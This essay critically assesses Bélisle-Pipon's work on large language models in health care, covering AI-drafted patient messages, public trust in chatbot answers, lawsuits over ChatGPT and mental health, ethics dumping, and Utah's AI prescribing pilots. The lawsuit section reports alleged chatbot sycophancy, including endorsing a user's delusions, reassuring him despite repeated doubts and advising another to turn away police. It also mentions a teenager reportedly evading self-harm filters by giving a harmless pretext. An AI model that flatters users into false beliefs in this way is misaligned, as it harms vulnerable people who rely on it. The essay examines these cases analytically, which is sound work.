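Bélisle-Pipon says clinicians lack time, and this is easiest to see in messages to patients, which hospitals increasingly have AI draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI drafts with what clinicians wrote. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old patient taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant.

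A doctor checking that draft for errors could easily have approved it, because nothing in it was obviously false and its fault was a missing question. To notice the omission, the doctor would have had to think about the patient from scratch, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

Sarah Preum, who co-led the study, worries that doctors will be "playing AI janitor". Her colleague Tim Burdick reports that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but he thinks rewriting three quarters of a draft may take longer than starting over. Adapting the model to each physician's style reduced editing by 26%. The study measured how much text would need to change, not how long doctors spent changing it, so the claim that drafts slow doctors down is still a prediction. It also didn't measure how many bad drafts doctors sent unchanged, which matters most for overreliance.

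### What the public does with the answers

Bélisle-Pipon supports the claim that people more readily accept fluent text by citing Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They ran three experiments with a total of 300 lay participants, using answers from GPT-3 and from doctors on an online forum. In one experiment, participants rated answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two was not significant. Participants also found the AI answers easier to understand, which fits the idea that people trust clear writing more.

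The participants were imagining themselves as patients, the answers came from GPT-3, which is now very old, and "inaccurate" included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe". The study shows that lay readers can't tell good medical answers from bad ones by reading them, but not that they prefer chatbots to doctors. In another of the experiments, people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as written by a doctor. In a clinic survey, *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, patients gave doctors' recommendations a median confidence rating of 5 and LLMs' a 2.

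In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. The two groups judged urgency about equally well.

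Participants often scored poorly because they left out important symptoms and then failed to pick the right suggestion from a list that was mostly wrong. Overreliance can't explain most of the low scores. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, so anyone who copied out every suggestion would have scored about twice as well. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues' result suggests that a model's exam score is a poor guide to how much it will help the public.

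Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, a product made for this purpose, and collected 960 responses to 60 written cases. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the advice was not urgent enough. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned a severe asthma attack. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the system never underestimated the urgency. No patients took part, so the study shows what could happen to someone who trusted the advice but not how many people would trust it.

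A more basic objection to Bélisle-Pipon is that many users have no doctor to ask. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For someone without a doctor, the fair comparison is with a search engine, a relative or no help at all. The objection is serious, but the trials don't settle whether chatbots help people in this position. Penda's tool supported a trained clinician, and Bean and colleagues' participants did no better with a chatbot than with their usual methods. The case is easier to make for modest uses. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, accepts that chatbots can help people understand medical jargon or prepare questions for a doctor's visit.

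### When the chatbot seems to care

Bélisle-Pipon's argument about trust is strongest in mental health, because users there may trust a chatbot as a companion as well as a source of facts. In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) borrow the term "therapeutic misconception" from research ethics, where it originally described people in clinical trials who assume that the trial exists to treat them, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. They apply it to users who wrongly believe a chatbot is meant to treat them, and so overestimate its benefits and underestimate its limits.

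Their example is Jane, an invented patient with depression and anxiety who lives two hours from her therapist and loses her job. The therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot that will track Jane's mood and offer cognitive behavioural therapy exercises between less frequent sessions. Jane improves and comes to confide in it more than she did in her therapist. Then a new job makes her anxious, and she tells the chatbot she is having suicidal thoughts. It offers exercises and helplines and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot could not give her the care she needed.

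Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe four routes to the misconception:

- **Marketing:** Companies advertise therapeutic techniques while denying that they offer therapy. The website of one app, Woebot, said that it should not replace clinical care but also promoted it as support for when traditional care isn't available.
- **The digital therapeutic alliance:** This is the bond a user feels with a chatbot, modelled on the bond between patient and therapist. Woebot told users "I'm really proud of you", and some felt that it was a real person who cared, although it reminded them that it wasn't.
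- **Bias:** A chatbot may serve some groups badly because its developers left them out of its design and training data, while those users expect the same benefit as everyone else.
- **Autonomy:** Constant availability can make users feel self-reliant while it isolates them from other people.

Jane's story is mild. The chatbot did deliver some therapy, so her expectations were not absurd, and the human backup worked. The paper also notes that such tools can reach people who can't afford or travel to a therapist. Its warning applies more strongly to a general chatbot with no therapist as backup.

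### The seven lawsuits

In *Fatal deception*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues that this has now happened. He discusses seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California in late 2025 over ChatGPT users aged 17 to 48. Four of the users died by suicide, and the other three suffered delusions or psychosis, according to the complaints. No court had ruled on the allegations when he published the article in March 2026. He relies on the plaintiffs' account and does not set out OpenAI's defence.

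Bélisle-Pipon's main explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A therapist accepts a patient's feelings but challenges distorted beliefs, whereas a sycophantic chatbot endorses both. Jacob Irwin, 30, believed he had invented faster-than-light travel. According to his complaint, ChatGPT called the theory "groundbreaking", and he later spent 63 days in psychiatric hospital care. Allan Brooks, 48, thought he had discovered mathematics that could break security systems. He allegedly asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and it reassured him. Hannah Madden, 32, alleges that ChatGPT advised her to turn away police who had come to check on her at her family's request.

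The Brooks case shows why sycophancy is worse than ordinary error. A doctor who doubts a dose can look it up elsewhere, but Brooks took his doubts back to the chatbot, whose answers gave him no independent check. Bélisle-Pipon adds that a chatbot can cut users off from the relatives and friends who might have corrected them.

If the chat logs are authentic, they can show what ChatGPT wrote and that such failures are possible. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already becoming ill, and lawyers choose the most damaging passages. A court with the full logs and medical records could examine this more closely. Brooks reportedly had no history of mental illness, which makes an existing illness a less likely explanation but doesn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

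The seven complaints are almost no help in estimating how often harm occurs, because the rate depends on how many distressed users there were. Seven cases among a thousand such users would be very different from seven among ten million. The complaints also don't cover everyone harmed, since most people who suffer harm never sue.

Bélisle-Pipon calls the lawsuits a "grim substantiation" of the 2023 paper and notes that all seven cite it. Those citations make the lawsuits weaker confirmation, because lawyers who had read the framework may have selected and described the facts to fit it.

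He also claims that the harm follows from design for engagement, meaning that the makers wanted to keep people talking. The evidence for sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for this motive. He reports that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's sycophancy could validate doubts and fuel negative emotions. But a company can produce a flattering model without trying to lengthen conversations if it rewards answers that users like, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiment. Brooks says in his complaint that ChatGPT urged him to buy a subscription, which is suggestive, but one such message doesn't establish what OpenAI trained the model to do.

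To support the claim about motive, Bélisle-Pipon writes that developers often instruct models to put helpfulness and engagement "above all else", and gives Anthropic's "Soul Overview" as an example. He quotes no passage that ranks them this way, so the claim is unverified. Even if he were right about the "Soul Overview", a document about Anthropic's Claude would not be evidence of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT.

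His criticism of the safeguards has firmer support, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tested some of them under controlled conditions. They gave ChatGPT Health 14 versions of cases involving suicidal thoughts, with 16 variations of each. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only four of the 14. The banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had, although those with a method in mind are usually at greater risk.

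## Who answers for an error, and the safeguards he asks for

Suppose a doctor prescribes daily methotrexate because a chatbot wrote "once daily", and the patient becomes seriously ill. The developer had warned users that the chatbot makes mistakes. The hospital had bought the tool and told staff to check its output. The regulator had published principles on transparency. The developer, hospital and regulator can all blame the doctor, because the doctor signed the prescription.

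Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024), in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, argue that ethical responsibility for AI is often passed to people who lack the power or resources to carry it. They call this ethics dumping.

### From drug trials to chatbots

The term comes from research ethics, where it describes researchers from a strictly regulated country who run ethically doubtful studies where oversight is weaker, for example drug trials on poor patients who may never benefit from the drug. The word "dumping" is older and comes from trade, where a large company undercuts local competitors until they go out of business. According to Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, in AI the duty moves to the weaker party, rather than the doubtful practice as in research.

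They describe four groups that can cause this. Developers build assumptions into systems that users can't inspect, or decline to add safeguards that only they could add. The paper's example is OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text, after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use it less with a watermark. People who write ethics guidelines issue principles too vague to act on. Institutions adopt tools without evaluating them properly and leave staff to supervise them. Governments impose rules without involving the people affected. Finland's AuroraAI, a programme for AI in public services, set up its ethics board only after much of the work was under way.

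In the methotrexate case, the developer could measure how often the model gets doses wrong, and the hospital could connect the model to a drug reference. The doctor can't do either, but knows the patient and can look up this particular dose in a minute, so some of the duty belongs with the doctor.

Near the end of the paper, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor concede that some transfers of responsibility are necessary, provided that support and resources go with them. This condition is more useful than the four categories because a hospital can check it. Asking a pharmacist to review doses suggested by a chatbot is fair if the pharmacist gets a drug reference, time to use it and the authority to stop a bad prescription, but it is dumping if the task is just added to a full day's work.

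Without that test, the charge would be very hard to avoid. The paper criticizes guidelines as too general and government rules as too uniform, and proposes involving the people affected in writing both. That would probably help, but someone would still have to decide who checks the dose.

### Why a warning is not enough

ChatGPT carries a standard notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Bélisle-Pipon considers this inadequate in a clinic because it makes users responsible for fact-checking without giving them the means to do it. He also worries that fuller notices would become like consumer terms and conditions, which companies make so long that nobody reads them.

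A disclaimer also doesn't help a doctor decide which answer to look up, because the same notice appears under "once weekly" and "once daily". A confidence score could help if it were accurate. Bélisle-Pipon recommends both disclaimers and confidence scores, so his objection is to relying on disclosure alone.

Bélisle-Pipon quotes Harrer, another writer on LLMs in medicine, who defends OpenAI on the grounds that it never advertised ChatGPT as a trustworthy adviser. That defence was reasonable for an experimental general chatbot, but it is much weaker for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI made for health questions.

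### A quotation that is not in the Blueprint

Bélisle-Pipon also claims official support for his advice. He writes that the Notice and Explanation section of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) "requires" medical professionals not to use AI as a standalone source of information or advice. He presents this, and the statement that human experts should rigorously validate all outputs before clinical use, as a direct quotation.

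The quoted words do not appear in that section or anywhere else in the body of the Blueprint. The section covers automated systems in general and recommends plain-language notices stating that a system is in use, who is responsible for it and why it produced a given result. The Blueprint also cannot require anything, since its second page describes it as non-binding.

According to the closest passage, which is in a separate section on human alternatives, automated systems should not directly intervene in high-risk situations such as medical care "without human consideration". This is a weaker demand, because a doctor who glanced at the methotrexate answer before signing might satisfy it.

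The misattributed words closely match Bélisle-Pipon's own advice earlier in the article. It is unclear how they came to be in quotation marks. The advice may still be sound without the Blueprint, but it loses its official backing. The mistake also illustrates his warning about plausible text, because the quotation sounds right and a reader would have to search a long document to find that it isn't there.

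Bélisle-Pipon and Victor's paper, published a month earlier, quotes the same section accurately but complains that it doesn't specify when developers must provide a notice and when deploying organisations must. Their complaint is only partly fair. The Blueprint's technical companion makes the entity using the system, which here would be the hospital, responsible for publishing documentation. But it doesn't clearly say who must give the hospital the facts about the model, which the hospital can't produce itself.

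### Who would be left to check

Expert checks also depend on having enough experts. In 2025 the head of Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, told staff to prove that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire anyone. In *Prove AI Can't Care First*, Bélisle-Pipon imagines a hospital with the same rule. He is happy for AI to process claims or flag anomalies in scans, but he objects to making nurses and doctors justify their jobs by comparison with automation, because much of their work is hard to list as tasks. A nurse who notices a slight change in a patient's pain is using knowledge that a comparison of tasks would probably miss.

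The same goes for catching errors. A pharmacist's routine checks may look easy to automate until a methotrexate prescription gets through with the dose mistakenly set to daily instead of weekly. The essay names no hospital that has adopted such a rule, so it is a warning about where budget pressure could lead.

Bélisle-Pipon's 2026 essay, *When AI Rents Humans*, is bleaker. It starts from RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents pay people in cryptocurrency for physical tasks such as collecting packages. He fears a class of "care technicians" who answer to an algorithm instead of the patient. He thinks AI will manage clinicians more than replace them, by assigning small tasks and verifying that they were done. A nurse whose software schedules a daily dose and records whether she gives it on time has little encouragement to stop and question the dose. Bélisle-Pipon calls such pauses "friction"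 and thinks judgement happens during them.

He admits that hospitals were dividing care into measurable units long before AI, so software is at most speeding up an old trend. The Kenyan trial also shows that an AI tool need not direct its users, since Penda's clinical officers often set aside part or all of its advice. But most of that advice was sound, so friction can also harm patients.

### What he asks for

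His proposals come mainly from the 2024 article, which covers medicine in general, and from "Fatal deception", which is about chatbots and mental health.

| Year | Safeguard | Specific enough to test? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Experts validate the system's design and outputs before clinical use | Partly. He sets no acceptable error rate |
| 2024 | Clinicians use LLMs only as a supplement | Partly. A hospital could record whether they consulted another source |
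| 2024 | Clinicians learn that convincing output may be wrong | Yes, by planting errors and counting how many they catch |
| 2024 | Interfaces make limits visible, for example with confidence scores | Yes. About 90% of answers marked "90%" should be right |
| 2024 | Developers, policymakers and health institutions uphold standards whatever the regulatory environment | No. He names no specific duty or penalty |
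| 2026 | Companies avoid words like "coach" and "confidant" for unregulated chatbots, and constantly display that the product is an AI | Yes |
| 2026 | In high-risk conversations, the chatbot states that it is an AI and withholds validation | Partly. "High-risk" needs a definition |
| 2026 | Platforms enforce breaks or limits, such as a message cap over 48 hours | Yes, once somebody chooses the number |
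| 2026 | AI only supplements human care, and people take over in a crisis | Partly. He gives no response time |
| 2026 | Chatbots refuse requests involving self-harm or violence as firmly as requests for copyrighted text | Yes, with test requests that include disguised ones |

He also wants LLMs to check their answers against trusted databases, and clinicians to be able to see why a system made a recommendation.

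The mental health proposals are more concrete, but some are more convincing than others. Bélisle-Pipon supports firm refusals by noting that, according to the lawsuits, ChatGPT reliably refuses to reproduce song lyrics. This shows that developers can build strict refusals when they want to. But software can check a passage against known lyrics, whereas a dangerous request may look innocent. In one of the lawsuits, a 17-year-old allegedly got past the filters by giving a harmless reason for his question. A filter strict enough to stop him might also turn away many people whose reasons were genuine. Such a filter may still be worth having, but it would be harder to build than the comparison with copyright suggests.

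His proposal for constant disclaimers is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He says users easily ignore warnings, and Woebot's reminders that it wasn't a person did not convince everyone. Interrupting a dangerous conversation might work better than a permanent label. He cites no trial of either measure, or of usage caps. Caps could also cut off a distressed person who has nobody else to talk to at the time.

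Human escalation addresses a clearer gap. He reports that OpenAI confirmed users can't trigger human review from within ChatGPT. He also discusses the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had reportedly banned the suspect's account months earlier over violent ideation but didn't tell the police, citing its internal risk thresholds and concern about "over-enforcement". A duty to escalate would also need a threshold, and Bélisle-Pipon doesn't say where he would set it. If it is low, police may visit many people who only wanted to talk, and others may stop confiding in anyone.

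### Experts who have no time

He asks experts to validate outputs but also says that clinicians lack the time to verify everything. These positions seem to conflict, and how seriously depends on what "validate" means. If experts test a large sample of answers once, before a hospital adopts a system, busy doctors don't have to do the checking. If experts must check each answer before anyone acts on it, the lack of time is still a problem. The sentence he misattributes to the Blueprint has the phrase "all outputs", which suggests the second reading.

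The best reply is that the hospital should provide the time. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, argue that safe use can't plausibly depend on individual vigilance. They want hospitals to build review into the workflow, keep a record of what the LLM wrote and what the clinician changed, and set up clear routes for disputed answers. Software can also do part of the checking. For example, a fixed rule can block daily methotrexate for arthritis even when a clinician is too tired to notice the error.

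If Bélisle-Pipon is right about checking, hospitals should drop some uses of LLMs because safe use would take as long as doing the work without them. He doesn't quite say this, though it follows from his position. For example, if a doctor takes three minutes to write a message and two minutes to check an AI draft, and has to rewrite one draft in three from scratch, the average time per message with the tool is 2 + ⅓ × 3 = 3 minutes, the same as without it.

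### Shared by whom?

He calls for shared responsibility, but this can easily leave duties unassigned, which is the fault he and Victor find in the Blueprint. After the methotrexate error, the developer, hospital and doctor could all agree that they share responsibility and still disagree about who should have caught it.

The two positions are compatible if sharing means that each party has its own named duties. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor do ask for clear accountability and for independent bodies that can investigate breaches and impose penalties. But neither they nor the 2024 article set out a full division. For the wrong dose, it might look like this:

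- The developer publishes the model's error rate on dosing questions and tells hospitals when an update changes it.
- The hospital connects the model to a drug reference, pays for checking time and records errors.
- The doctor compares the dose with the reference and considers whether it suits the patient.
- The regulator sets the dosing test and investigates serious harm.

An investigator could use a list like this to find out which step failed, rather than having only the doctor's signature as clear evidence of who was responsible.

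### Who is liable now

The law does not yet assign responsibility so clearly. Yang and Xu write that clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable for patient care when they use an LLM. The responsibility of others is much less settled. Velmovitsky, Arbuckle and Papadopoulou (2026), in *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models*, call responsibility for harmful LLM-assisted decisions "unresolved" and consider this a critical gap. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, was asked whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does. She replied that courts haven't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

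The doctor is therefore the only party whose liability is fairly clear. This supports Bélisle-Pipon's complaint, although a court might still hold developers liable.

US device law also depends on the clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. In effect, this transfers the job of checking the software from the agency to the doctor, which is fair by the test in the ethics dumping paper only if the doctor has time to do the review.

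The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts more of the burden on manufacturers. It treats many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a one-year delay. In its 2025 guidance on machine-learning medical devices, Health Canada asks manufacturers for evidence of safety and effectiveness and for plans to monitor performance after sale. All of these rules depend heavily on what a product is for, so they may not cover a general chatbot that a doctor asks about methotrexate.

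### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah allows an AI to prescribe, which goes further than most of this debate assumes. In the state's first pilot, Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans.

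In October 2026 the state allowed new prescriptions too. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a service from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, starting at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

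How much can these reviews show? If physicians review *n* patients and find no serious error, the highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers found no errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. For 500 patients the limit is about 0.6%, and for the 1,250 in the renewal pilot it is about 0.24%. These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error, which the studies of automation bias make doubtful. An undetected error rate of 0.6% might be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for methotrexate.

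The acne pilot starts well by Bélisle-Pipon's standards, with experts validating every output, but fails them after the 100th patient, when the AI is no longer a supplement to a physician's decision. However, Utah specifies who checks what and when, which his proposals do not. Loosening supervision in stages, on low-risk drugs, seems a reasonable way to collect the evidence both sides lack, provided the state is willing to tighten it again.

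Utah is also clearer than the courts about some questions of liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers the acne pilot for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm keep any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The same clause leaves out the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which is a party to the agreement and would ordinarily enforce the licensing rules.

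Drug Topics (2026) quotes a commentator who says Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes when renewing prescriptions. Doctronic also says it has a malpractice policy for the AI. Responsibility should come with resources such as insurance. But in later phases the AI will decide independently while a Doctronic physician is still listed as the prescriber. If that physician has no real chance to review the decision, the listing comes close to ethics dumping.

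### The forecast of deregulation

In December 2024 Bélisle-Pipon expected the incoming Trump administration to remove AI rules, and warned of "perhaps an AI regulation winter". He also pointed to lobbying by BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group that represents companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. He was right about the direction of federal policy, which was not difficult to predict because Trump had already announced plans to undo Biden's AI policies. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

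"Winter" is too strong a word for medicine. Malpractice law and device law still apply, and Utah attached detailed conditions when it relaxed its licensing rules. Patients also lost no legal protection when the Blueprint fell out of favour, because it had never given them any.

His conclusion that safeguards should not depend on who is in government holds up better than the forecast, but only for some safeguards. A hospital can require a drug-reference check under any president, but it can't force a developer to publish error rates. If the developer refuses, a hospital acting alone can only buy a different product.
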